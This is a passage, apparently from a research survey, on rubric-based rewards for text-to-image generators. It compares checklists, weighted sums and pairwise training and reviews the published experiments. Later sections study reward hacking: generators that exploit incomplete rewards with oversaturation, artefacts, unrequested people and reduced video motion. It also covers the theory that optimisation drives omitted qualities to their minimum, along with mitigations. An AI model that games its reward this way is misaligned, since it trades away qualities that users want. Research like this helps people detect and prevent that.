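The abstract of *RubricRL* mentions weights that adapt to the prompt, but this formula has none. The choice of criteria has a similar effect, because an aspect with three criteria counts three times as much as an aspect with one. A picture without the dog would lose three points out of ten for one mistake, because it would fail on the number of dogs, the sweater and the dog's action. The reserved places also give prompt match 60 or 70 per cent of the reward, whatever the picture is for.

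Whether A or B wins under the checklist depends on the score an attribute needs for the judge to answer yes. If a 3 is enough, B passes all three attributes and A only two, so B wins. If a yes requires a 4, A passes two and B none, so A wins. The instructions define a 1 as fully satisfying the criterion and a 0 as clearly failing it, but B's mediocre hands do neither. *Lens* (2026), which describes the training of another text-to-image model, uses almost the same wording with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. If the prompt does not mention hands, they may also lack their own criterion and fall under a general one for realism or visual quality, where a judge could easily overlook them.

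Ten annotators checked 1,000 of the criteria, written for 100 prompts. They judged 98.1 per cent consistent with the prompt and found invented requirements in only 0.95 per cent. The model therefore rarely writes a wrong criterion, but this check, like the check of the painting labels, could not detect omissions.

The reinforcement learning described above then uses this reward. For models that build images piece by piece rather than by removing noise, the program generates 16 images per prompt and trains on four, some chosen for their high reward and the rest at random. With ten yes-or-no answers, only eleven rewards are possible. If all four images get the same reward, none is better than the average, and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

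### What each method keeps of the rubric

| Method | Result for A and B | Weights | Trade-offs between attributes | Merits alongside faults | Criteria that vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A wins with equal weights | Yes | Fixed by the weights | Merged into one score | Only if the rubric allows it |
| Dominance | No training pair | Only within a dimension | Left out, except within a dimension | Only in pairs without a conflict | Only if the rubric allows it |
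| Positive and negative labels | No comparison; each image used alone | No | Left out | Yes | With the finished image |
| Checklist per prompt | Depends on the pass mark | Through the number of criteria | Fixed by counting | Merged into one score | With the prompt |

A checklist written before the image exists can cover anything the prompt implies, but it can't be adapted to what the generator produces. For example, if a garden prompt leads to a composition that radiates from a point, the painting tree has a label for an unclear centre, but the checklist includes a criterion for it only by chance. However, every image from the prompt is scored on the same ten checklist criteria, so these scores are easier to compare than fault counts from the painting tree.

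None of the four methods, in its basic form, can represent a painter's view that bad hands ruin a portrait but hardly matter in a distant crowd. A weighted sum could if its weights changed with the subject, and a checklist could if it added criteria about hands for portraits. Ban and colleagues' veto comes closest because it applies only to prompts where the fault matters, but they did not build a detector for bad hands.

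Developers can also combine methods after training. Ban and colleagues train one version of the generator with vetoes and one without, then average the changes that training made to each version's parameters. This avoids fitting every aim into a single reward, but people can't interpret averaged parameters the way they can the weights in a weighted sum.

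## Does a more detailed rubric produce better images?

Rubric designers can add detail by describing each criterion more fully, adding criteria, or asking judges to record more about each one. A few experiments change one of these and retrain the same generator. Others compare a whole rubric with a single score from a reward model.

The results depend on how researchers judge the images after training. Suppose a rubric counts an unbroken circle as a fault, and the generator learns to lay a leaf across the edge of every circle. The fault count falls, even if painters find the leaves silly. Scoring images with the training rubric can show that the generator learned the rubric, but researchers need an independent test to show that the images improved.

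### One sentence or a full checklist

Wang and colleagues ran the best test of fuller descriptions. They trained their skin-disease generator with DPO twice, once using a single expert-written sentence about each disease and once using the five-part checklists. The generator redraws a real photograph of one disease so that it shows another. The researchers then trained a classifier to name the disease in a photograph, using 3,100 real photographs and 3,100 generated ones.

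They tested the classifier on another 3,100 real photographs with known diagnoses, so neither GPT-4o nor the checklist had any influence on the marking. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers, ResNet18 and the stronger DINOv2:

| Training data for the classifier | ResNet18 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 29.31% | 49.89% |
| Plus synthetic images, no expert feedback | 31.45% | 50.71% |
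| Plus synthetic images, one-sentence descriptions | 32.83% | 51.16% |
| Plus synthetic images, full checklists | 38.33% | 55.01% |

With ResNet18, the one-sentence descriptions led to a gain of 3.52 points and the full checklists to a gain of 9.02. Synthetic images made without any feedback added 2.14 points, so the descriptions contributed only about 1.4 points and the checklists about 6.9. This is good evidence that the extra detail helped.

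The DINOv2 result for the one-sentence version is less certain because its four published figures (accuracy, precision, recall and a combined measure) are identical to those for another version of the generator, which learned from the full checklists through a reward model. One of the two rows may be a copying error.

That other version follows an older approach from pathology. Sun, Goldgof and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge Using Human Feedback*, had pathologists check synthetic bone marrow images against a list of requirements for clinical plausibility. The team trained a reward model on the yes-or-no feedback, then used it to train the generator. When Wang and colleagues used a reward model with GPT-4o's checklist answers, ResNet18 gained 4.18 points. Changing the training method therefore reduced the gain almost as much as replacing the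 checklists with single sentences did.

It is also unclear which part of the extra detail mattered. The full checklist gives GPT-4o more information about the disease, but it also splits the judgement into five answers, which makes it easier to rank two imperfect images. Giving GPT-4o the full description and asking for a single verdict would separate these two effects.

Classifier accuracy is also an imperfect measure of image quality. A picture with exaggerated rings might teach a classifier to recognise erythema multiforme better than a realistic one would. Still, the images were meant for training classifiers, and they were most useful where real photographs were scarce. With only 310 real photographs, the full-checklist version raised DINOv2's accuracy from 26.45 to 37.39 per cent. On a second dataset, SCIN, it raised ResNet18's accuracy from 23.13 to 29.43 per cent. Neither test included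 the one-sentence version, so they support expert feedback in general more than detailed feedback.

### Four criteria or twelve

*RubricRL* varies the number of criteria written for each prompt. The table shows how a generator built on the language model Phi3 performed on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colours and positions:

| Criteria per prompt | Overall | Counting | Position | Colours of particular objects |
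|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76.2% | 45.6% | 72.0% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 46.3% | 75.8% | 68.0% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 61.3% | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| 12 | 84.3% | 61.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% |

Counting hardly improved with four criteria but improved by more than 15 points with ten, probably because a longer list is more likely to include the number of each object. Going from ten to twelve brought no further overall gain, and *RubricRL* suggests that the additional criteria were redundant or barely relevant. The best number of criteria may be higher for prompts that describe crowded scenes.

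A longer rubric also needs a judge that can apply it. With ten criteria, replacing o4-mini with the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL reduced the overall score from 84.7 to 79.1 per cent, about what o4-mini achieved with four criteria. The largest Qwen version tested reached 81.2 per cent.

GenEval is not a fully independent test of this rubric, because the instructions for choosing criteria mention GenEval by name and reserve most of the ten slots for the kinds of things it tests. The experiment therefore shows that more criteria about objects, numbers and positions help a generator get these right, but not that a longer rubric makes pictures more beautiful.

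*VisionReward* has a much longer list, but its training results are weaker evidence on whether length helps. For video, Xu, Huang and colleagues use 64 yes-or-no questions, while VideoScore, an earlier reward model, uses five dimensions. Video generators trained with *VisionReward* had a pairwise win rate 31.6 per cent higher than the same generators trained with VideoScore. *VisionReward* was also better at predicting which of two six-second videos people preferred, with 72.1 per cent accuracy against 54.9. Its advantage in training could come from the number of questions, but also from better data, a better judge or the dominance rule for selecting training pairs.

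### How much to record about each criterion

Meng and colleagues kept the seven dimensions of the painting rubric but varied the form of the labels. One version averaged all seven dimensions into a single score, another gave each dimension a win or a loss, and the full version used all the positive and negative labels. These versions differ in how much information the generator gets about each dimension, so comparing them doesn't test whether a rubric should cover more dimensions.

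| Form of the labels | Faults per image | FID | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.84 | 89.48 | 0.265 | 0.518 |
| One averaged score | 5.84 | 91.99 | 0.265 | 0.519 |
| Win or loss on each dimension | 5.27 | 87.43 | 0.292 | 0.930 |
| All positive and negative labels | 5.18 | 87.37 | 0.304 | 0.931 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones, so lower is better. HPSv2 and ImageReward are reward models trained on general human preferences.

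Meng and colleagues conclude that performance rises with the detail of the labels. But training on the averaged score left the generator with the same number of faults and nearly the same preference scores. Even a crude signal should improve a generator somewhat, so this version may have failed to train properly. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO also reduces each comparison to one winner and one loser, yet it raised the ImageReward score to 0.919. It did much less to reduce the painters' faults, which fell only to 5.79 per image.

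Moving from wins and losses to full labels removed only 0.09 faults per image, averaged over just 300 images. Other changes reduced faults more. Training on all the paintings instead of half lowered the average from 5.53 to 5.18. Raising ω from 2 to 2.5, which makes the auxiliary model exaggerate merits over faults more strongly, lowered it further to 4.94, although FID rose to 88.91.

The outside preference scores do not clearly show which version is better. ImageReward gives the two versions almost the same score. HPSv2 favours the version trained on full labels, by 0.304 to 0.292, but this advantage seems to depend on the choice of ω. With ω at 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2, that version scores 0.284 and 0.287, below the 0.292 of the version trained on wins and losses.

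Another problem with the fault counts is that the same agent labelled the training paintings and counted the faults in the generated ones. If it tends to overlook unclear centres, the generator learns little about avoiding them, and the final count misses them too. If it wrongly marks some soft edges as faults, the generator can lower its count by removing soft edges that a painter would keep.

In *RubricRL*, scoring each criterion in more detail made the results worse. Training on graded scores gave 81.7 per cent on GenEval, compared with 84.7 per cent for yes-or-no scores. The gap was larger for the colours of particular objects, at 67.3 against 76.5 per cent. *RubricRL* explains that such criteria are either met or not. If a prompt asks for three dogs, giving partial credit for two rewards an incorrect picture. Graded scores may suit qualities that vary by degree, such as colour harmony,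 but GenEval doesn't test these.

### Written criteria or a single preference score

Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on different rewards and tested it on TIIF and UniGenBench++, two benchmarks for following prompts. One reward was the HPSv3 score. Another came from their own rubric, which Qwen3-VL-8B applied and which has about 20 weighted criteria learned from HPSv3's training data. They also tried AutoRule, an older method that extracts criteria from models' explanations but weights them equally.

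| Reward used in training | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Learned rubric | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

The learned rubric had the best result in all four tests, whereas HPSv3 made the generator worse on UniGenBench++. Other researchers built both benchmarks, so these results are more independent than a score on the learned criteria would be.

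The two rewards use different judges, though, so these results don't isolate the effect of detail. Kao and colleagues did not train a version on a single overall score from Qwen3-VL-8B, so some of the gain may come from the judge. AutoRule came within 0.7 points of the learned rubric in three of the four tests, which suggests that carefully selecting and weighting the criteria added little in those tests.

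The benchmarks divide their results into categories, 38 in all if short and long prompts count separately. The learned rubric beat HPSv3 in 31 of them, tied in one and lost in six. The table shows some of the largest gains and some of the exceptions:

| Category | Before this training | HPSv3 | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, TIIF short | 66.8 | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| Style, TIIF long | 63.3 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
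| Logic, UniGenBench++ long | 41.7 | 42.7 | 50.1 |
| Action, UniGenBench++ short | 61.1 | 55.5 | 62.6 |
| Grammar, UniGenBench++ short | 62.3 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| Relations, TIIF long | 73.5 | 70.9 | 69.8 |
| Text in the image, TIIF long | 30.3 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Text in the image, UniGenBench++ short | 15.5 | 17.2 | 16.7 |

Training on the rubric lowered the score for relations between objects in long TIIF prompts, leaving it slightly below the score from training on HPSv3. It also lowered the score for grammar in short UniGenBench++ prompts, though less than HPSv3 did. The two rewards gave similar results for text in the image in these two tests. The large gain in style calls for some caution because the scores are consistent with a test of only 30 prompts, which would make the rubric's lead over HPSv3 five prompts.

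The rubric's content does not explain these gains very well. Its most heavily weighted criterion (1.52) rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere. Another, weighted 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above correct text or object counts if the picture is much more attractive as a result. Yet some of the biggest improvements were in reasoning and logic. The judge receives the prompt with every criterion, so how well the picture matches the prompt overall may affect its answers about lighting too.

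*RubricRL* found that checklists had a similar advantage over single scores. Training the generator Qwen-Image on HPSv2 lowered its GenEval result from 84.1 to 79.4 per cent, while training on a checklist for each prompt raised it to 90.9. The gap was much smaller on DPG-Bench, a benchmark with longer prompts, where the checklist reached 86.2 and HPSv2 85.3. The checklist did not improve counting in a small generator built on Qwen2.5, whose GenEval counting score went from 25.0 to 24.7 per cent. *RubricRL* attributes this to o4-mini miscounting tangled or overlapping objects, which are common in the output of a weak generator.

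Both projects also asked people which images they preferred. Kao and colleagues showed 30 graduate students four images for each of 20 prompts: one from the original generator and one each from the versions trained on a reward model, on AutoRule and on the learned rubric. The students chose the image from the learned-rubric version 44.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. In a similar study with 100 prompts, users chose the images from *RubricRL* most often.

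The students' preference is useful evidence because they chose a whole image rather than scoring it on the learned criteria. But Kao and colleagues do not report how the other 55.2 per cent of choices were divided, so the margin over the next-best version is unknown. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, from 40.7 to 48.9 per cent, is about what 600 independent choices would give. The choices covered only 20 prompts, so the result for new prompts is less certain than this interval indicates.

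### Testing a generator on its own rubric

The medical experts who marked images from each version of the skin-disease generator used the same checklists as in training. Their results can be compared with the independent classifier test:

| Version of the generator | Images meeting at least three of five criteria | Change in ResNet18's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From text alone, no expert feedback | 2.0% | −3.74 points |
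| From a photograph, no expert feedback | 18.5% | +2.14 points |
| From a photograph, feedback through a reward model | 38.9% | +4.18 points |
| From a photograph, feedback through DPO | 55.5% | +9.02 points |

If the generator had only learned to exploit GPT-4o's mistakes, the experts should have noticed when they marked the images. But they could not reveal a problem with the checklist itself, since they used it too. The classifier results partly address this, because they put the four versions in the same order without using the checklist. A more direct test would be to ask dermatologists who do not know the intended disease to diagnose it from the images. Even for the best version, 44.5 per cent of images met no more than two criteria.

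For the painting project, Meng and colleagues collected similar human judgements from ten people aged 20 to 30 who had a professional background in art or design or were studying for one. For each of 150 prompts, the participants chose the better of two images on each of the rubric's seven dimensions. One image came from the new method and the other from a generator trained with ordinary DPO. They preferred the new method in 63.5 per cent of choices for SDXL and 84.1 per cent for FLUX. Both SDXL versions also had extra training that steers a generator away from dispreferred images.

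These participants did not depend on the labelling agent, so their choices are better evidence than its fault counts. However, the study compared two training methods, not a detailed and a simpler version of the same rubric. The participants also judged only the dimensions that the new method had been trained on. They did not say which painting was better overall, and nobody asked them about originality or emotion.

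On FLUX, the general reward models scored the two methods almost equally. ImageReward gave the new method 1.153 and DPO 1.152, and PickScore gave both 0.211, even though the agent counted 3.78 faults per image for the new method and 4.40 for DPO. People with art training may see improvements that models of general preference don't detect. Alternatively, the seven questions may have drawn their attention to exactly what FLUX had learned from the new method. Asking another group only which painting they preferred would help to decide between these explanations.

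A more detailed rubric seems to help most when it lists specific things the judge would otherwise miss, such as the rings of a lesion or the number of dogs. The dermatology experiment supports this with a test from outside the rubric, and *RubricRL* supports it with a benchmark that its criteria were partly chosen to match. For painting, full labels work slightly better than a win or a loss on each dimension, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the rubric's own fault count.

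## What happens to qualities the rubric leaves out?

Every rubric omits some qualities. The painting tree has no branch for originality or emotion, and the dermatologist's checklists don't cover sharpness or lighting. Training on a rubric may leave an omitted quality unchanged, improve it by accident, or make it worse. Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces, and their work helps explain when each outcome occurs.

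### Paying teachers for test results

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines contracts for workers who have several tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

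In the model, a teacher divides effort between tasks, and the school can pay only for results it can measure. Suppose tests measure basic skills perfectly and nobody can measure higher-order thinking. The best payment for each extra unit of effort on basic skills is then:

payment = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the teacher's costs of effort, is the amount of effort that moves away from thinking when effort on basic skills rises by one unit. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and the teacher spends half an hour less on thinking for each extra hour on basic skills, the best payment is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If the teacher spends a whole hour less, it is −1, so rewarding test scores would do more harm than good. The fraction can also be negative, because teaching one skill may make the other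 easier to teach. At −0.5, the best payment rises to 5, since rewarding basic skills also improves thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where a fixed wage is best. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that both kinds of work draw on the same total effort, that a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner, and that the builder willingly does some work without a bonus. Any bonus for speed then makes the builder stop paying attention to detail.

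A generator can usually draw passable hands before any preference training, much as the builder does some careful work without a bonus. The comparison is limited, because a generator earns no wages and does not get tired. Whether a reward for colour makes the hands worse depends on whether the two qualities compete.

### Optimising an incomplete list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem more generally. A person cares about several attributes, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but limits on what is possible eventually force trade-offs between them. The machine raises its score as high as it can.

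They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly to raise a measured one, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

For example, let a be the quality of a portrait's colours and b the quality of its hands. Let the portrait's true quality be √a + √b, so that an improvement counts for more where an attribute is poor. The sum a + b cannot exceed 2, and the rubric scores only a.

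| Stage of training | a (colours) | b (hands) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Room to improve | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| Limit reached | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| Colours gain at the expense of hands | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.82 |
| The same, further on | 1.90 | 0.10 | 1.69 |
| End | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 |

The rubric's score quadruples, but the portrait's quality is the same as at the start. Training on a alone never produces the best possible portrait, which has a = b = 1 and a quality of 2.

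Quality could also end lower than it started. If bad hands ruin a portrait, so that its quality is a × b, quality rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result, that quality can fall without limit. This result requires that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough. The second condition rarely holds for pictures, because there is a limit to how deformed a hand can be. The result that omitted attributes end at their minimum is more relevant, although real training usually stops long before the score reaches its maximum.

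Adding hands to the rubric does not help much if their weight is small. If the score is a + 0.1b, where a is the quality of the colours and b is the quality of the hands, each unit moved from hands to colours still raises the score by 0.9, so training produces the same result as before.

### Why early results can mislead

In the table, the first half of training does no harm. Researchers who check the portraits at a = 1 find better colours and unchanged hands, and may conclude that the rubric is safe. The hands get worse only after training runs out of improvements that leave them unchanged, and the rubric's score doesn't reveal the decline because it rises throughout. The example also assumes that training doesn't lower b until the score can't rise any other way. But b isn't part of the score, so the hands could get worse earlier.

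However, a decline in an omitted quality is not always a bad sign. If a portrait starts with a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, moving to a = b = 1 makes the hands worse but raises overall quality from 1.79 to 2.

Omitted qualities can also improve, because one change to an image may improve several qualities at once. A generator that learns to avoid blur will produce clearer faces and clearer hands, even if the rubric mentions only faces. Such links may not hold throughout long training. Among ordinary photographs, those with stronger colours may tend to be better, but a generator that keeps strengthening colours will eventually produce garish images.

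Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, observed both outcomes with the same reward. They trained two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2. GPT-4o then graded the images on a benchmark called WISE:

| Quality graded by GPT-4o | Smaller generator, before | After | Larger generator, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
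| Realism | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Aesthetics improved in both generators, but realism improved in the smaller one and declined in the larger one. This fits the example if the smaller, weaker generator could still improve one quality without losing another, and the larger, stronger one was closer to its limit. Two generators are too few to establish the pattern, and GPT-4o is an imperfect grader of realism. In tests by Parthasarathy and colleagues, GPT-4o and the other general models did little better than chance at recognising impossible poses.

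### Side effects of training on overall choices

When people choose which of two pictures is better overall, they can consider any quality, but a quality that rarely decides their choice has little influence on training. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one picture is prettier and the other has better hands. If people choose the prettier picture 80 times, the generator gets 80 examples that favor worse hands and only 20 that favor better ones.

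Xu, Huang and colleagues looked for such side effects using the questions from *VisionReward*. They generated images for 10,000 prompts with SDXL before and after training it by Diffusion-DPO on choices from *Pick-a-Pic*. For each of the 18 sub-dimensions, they compared how often *VisionReward* answered yes. Their 2024 preprint reports that aesthetics improved too strongly, while the images became somewhat less safe and showed more problems with human bodies. The published version is more cautious and mentions only biases across several dimensions.

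The evidence about bodies is weaker than it sounds, because the same judge was right only about a quarter of the time when asked whether hands were essentially correct. The preprint's scores for the broad dimensions, measured on another set of prompts, hardly show the problem. Composition rose from 0.755 to 0.765 and quality from 0.550 to 0.588. Fidelity, which includes human bodies, stayed at 0.009, and safety fell from −0.008 to −0.009.

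These broad scores could hide a real decline, because a gain in one sub-dimension can offset a loss in another and most of the questions about hands don't count toward the scores.

An experiment with video shows a similar effect more clearly. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained the generator CogVideoX-5B on pairs chosen by total score, and then on pairs in which the winner was at least as good on every dimension:

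| Training pairs | Match with the prompt | Movement | Objects keep their shape | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Chosen by total score | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| Winner at least as good on every dimension | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

When pairs were chosen by total score, the total rose but movement fell by more than a third. Movement makes up only about 1 per cent of the total, so even a large loss of movement barely lowers it. Objects also keep their shape more easily when they stay still, which may explain why the total rose as movement fell.

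Choosing pairs more strictly restored the match with the prompt but only some of the lost movement. This is surprising, because no winner in these pairs had a lower movement score than the loser. One possible reason is that many pairs were tied on movement. If the steadier video won those pairs for other reasons, the generator could still have learned to make videos with less movement.

### Artefacts that no reward penalises

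An artefact is a visible error in a generated image, such as a duplicated limb or a bent tennis racket. Hong and colleagues studied artefacts under several kinds of reward: HPSv2; Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present; HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO; and a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

Each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, often oversaturated pictures, and scores for including the right objects fell. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower scores for aesthetics and human preference. Artefacts appeared with every reward, including a human body merged with a bear's head.

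To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had found artefacts in one image and none in the other. They then checked which image each reward model scored higher:

| Model | Clean image higher | Tie | Image with artefacts higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
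| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPSv2 did little better than chance, and the aesthetic score favoured the damaged image more often than the clean one. The detector gave both images the same score in 71 per cent of pairs, presumably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. ImageReward did best of these models. Its annotators had ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies before they ranked the images, which may have made them pay more attention to such faults.

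These results explain why training does not remove artefacts, but they are weaker evidence that training causes artefacts, since the original Janus-Pro, especially the smaller version, was already far from perfect. GPT-4o's realism grades for the smaller version rose under every reward. For the larger version, they fell after training on HPSv2 or the detector alone, but rose after training on the prompt-matching model. An artefact may therefore predate training and remain because the reward gave no credit for removing it.

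### Unrequested people and changes of style

People who appear in images without being requested are easier to attribute to training, because a reward can favour them directly. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from a diffusion generator and trained it on about 800,000 of Ma and colleagues' comparisons. They then used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. As a check, they tracked the images' PickScore, which they had not used in training.

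At first, PickScore and the training score rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the training score levelled off or fluctuated. After 780 steps, some pictures contained people the prompt had not mentioned, and others looked like anime or illustrations when the prompt did not ask for a realistic style. Liu, Yang and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to score pictures higher if they contained people.

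The generator that Kao and colleagues trained on HPSv3 also added a person, this time to a picture of a chef's hat and a snowball. HPSv3 and the new reward model have very different designs but learned from the same comparisons. The preference for people may come from those comparisons, for example if raters often chose pictures with people for other reasons.

How style changes seems to depend on the reward. Ban and colleagues, whose reward model learned from Arena votes, had the opposite problem and had to guard against cartoons turning into photographs. If a rubric does not mention style, training can push it in either direction. Similar pressures may favour attractive faces or remove unconventional styles.

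### Fewer faults, but further from real images

The painting study may show the same kind of problem. When Meng and colleagues trained FLUX with their labels, the average number of faults per image fell from 5.12 to 3.78, but FID, the statistical distance from real images, rose from 95.69 to 104.71. However, all four outside scores for preference and aesthetics, including PickScore and ImageReward, improved.

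The rubric probably did not cause the rise in FID, since ordinary DPO also raised it, to 104.79. Meng and colleagues consider such a rise unavoidable after this kind of training and say it is particularly strong with FLUX. With SDXL, however, their method lowered FID.

In the SDXL experiment, stronger guidance from the rubric (a higher ω) reduced the fault count further but raised FID, meaning the pictures were statistically less like real ones.

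It is hard to tell whether anything valuable was lost, because a higher FID could mean that the pictures became less realistic, less varied or different in style. Real paintings also have faults, so a generator that avoided all faults would differ from them for a good reason. Painters could compare sets of twenty images from each setting and judge whether one set looks more repetitive, which neither the fault count nor a score for single images can show.

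### Combining rewards and adding a criterion for artefacts

The obvious remedy is to reward more qualities. Hong and colleagues tried this by combining existing rewards and adding a new one for artefacts, called ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a single question. They started with a simple question about unrealistic artefacts, then had a program use about 200 examples to revise it repeatedly so that it would separate clean images from damaged ones.

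One resulting version is a question about irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, with an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "no". ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs. The test suits ArtifactReward well, since Hong and colleagues designed the reward for this kind of fault.

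The table shows GPT-4o's grades for the larger generator after training on different combinations:

| Reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Four existing rewards | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

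Adding the detector to HPSv2 improved all three grades. Hong and colleagues call combined rewards only a partial solution because the pictures still contained artefacts and unnatural colours, but these grades suggest that the combination helped a good deal. Using four rewards brought little further benefit. All four measured either preference or prompt matching, so they did not cover the missing qualities.

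Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above that of the original generator, but lowered aesthetics compared with the same training without it. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop in aesthetics to less exaggerated colour, which would be an acceptable trade-off. But a plain picture also has fewer places for an artefact to appear, so the new reward could encourage dull pictures. People would have to compare the images to find out whether it does.

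The improvement was smaller on a second benchmark, where two specially trained models graded the images. For the smaller generator trained on HPSv2 and the detector, adding ArtifactReward raised the grade for clarity, authenticity and aesthetics only from 0.448 to 0.449. When HPSv2 was the only other reward, the grade rose from 0.424 to 0.446. A single extra question can evidently help, but how much it helps depends on the other rewards and on how the images are graded.

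### Staying close to the original generator

Another approach protects qualities without naming them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and the score reflected how the person values the measured ones, a higher score would always mean higher quality. In the portrait example, b would stay at 0.5, and quality would reach 1.93 and stay there. They acknowledge that this kind of protection is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

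The usual penalty for drifting from the original generator is a rough substitute for scoring the qualities the rubric omits. It does not distinguish the hands from the colours, so it discourages wanted changes along with unwanted ones. A strong penalty might stop the portrait at a = 1, with a quality of 1.71, where the hands are safe but much of the possible improvement is lost. A weak one might let the hands get worse. The penalty also preserves faults in the original generator.

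Liu, Yang and colleagues report that this penalty delayed reward hacking in their experiments, as did limiting the size of each update. With a different training method, continuing to train on the original image-generation task had a similar effect. They give no figures for the delay or for any loss of quality, so their results support using such limits but do not show how strong the limits should be.

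### Stopping early

Researchers can also stop training before the damage occurs. In the portrait example, the right time to stop is when a reaches 1.5, but they can only recognise it if they measure something besides a.

When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2, the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps, in an experiment planned for about 3,000. Such a sudden failure is easy to notice, but it came too late to serve as a warning because pictures from such training were already oversaturated.

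A separate score can reveal a slower decline, as PickScore did for Liu, Yang and colleagues. In a shorter run of 150 steps with another training method, PickScore rose along with the training score. But PickScore would be poor at detecting malformed hands, because its scores had almost no correlation with plausibility in the test by Liang and colleagues. If the separate score and the reward omit the same quality, both can keep rising while that quality gets worse.

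People who look at the pictures without a rubric are a better safeguard. They need to see pictures from several stages side by side, because a gradual loss of movement or variety is hard to notice in a single image.

### Revising the rubric during training

Stopping at the right moment still leaves the portrait with mediocre hands. If the researchers instead switch to scoring b at that point, quality can rise from 1.93 to 2 as the hands improve and the colours get somewhat worse. They would have to stop again when both reach 1, or the colours would become the neglected attribute.

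Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can work in their model if the person knows which attributes matter most at each moment and the machine does not change things too quickly between revisions. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when this helps a measured one. Otherwise, it could destroy something valuable for almost no gain, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off at once.

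Image researchers already do something like this when they examine a trained generator, notice a new fault and write a criterion for it. ArtifactReward came about this way, and experts could do the same at regular intervals. The skin-disease generator, for example, produced new images in 128 rounds. A dermatologist who looked at 20 images every 16 rounds would see 160 in total, far fewer than the full set, and could add a criterion whenever a new fault kept appearing.

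## Whose taste does the rubric carry into the generator?

A painter who adds a criterion for a new fault often relies on a standard that other painters reject, whereas a dermatologist can point to what the disease looks like. For example, raters can apply "harmonious colour" consistently only if they agree on which colours go together, so the people running the project give them examples and may turn away anyone who judges the examples differently. The raters then mark each picture yes or no, and the generator learns to avoid the colours that got a no. An orange face against a green wall will probably lose points, much as Fauvist paintings displeased their first critics, even though the criterion doesn't mention any school of painting.

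In the painting project, the generator picks up the rubric's taste in the second stage of training, which pushes it away from blurred edges even in pictures where a painter might want them, such as a harbour in fog.

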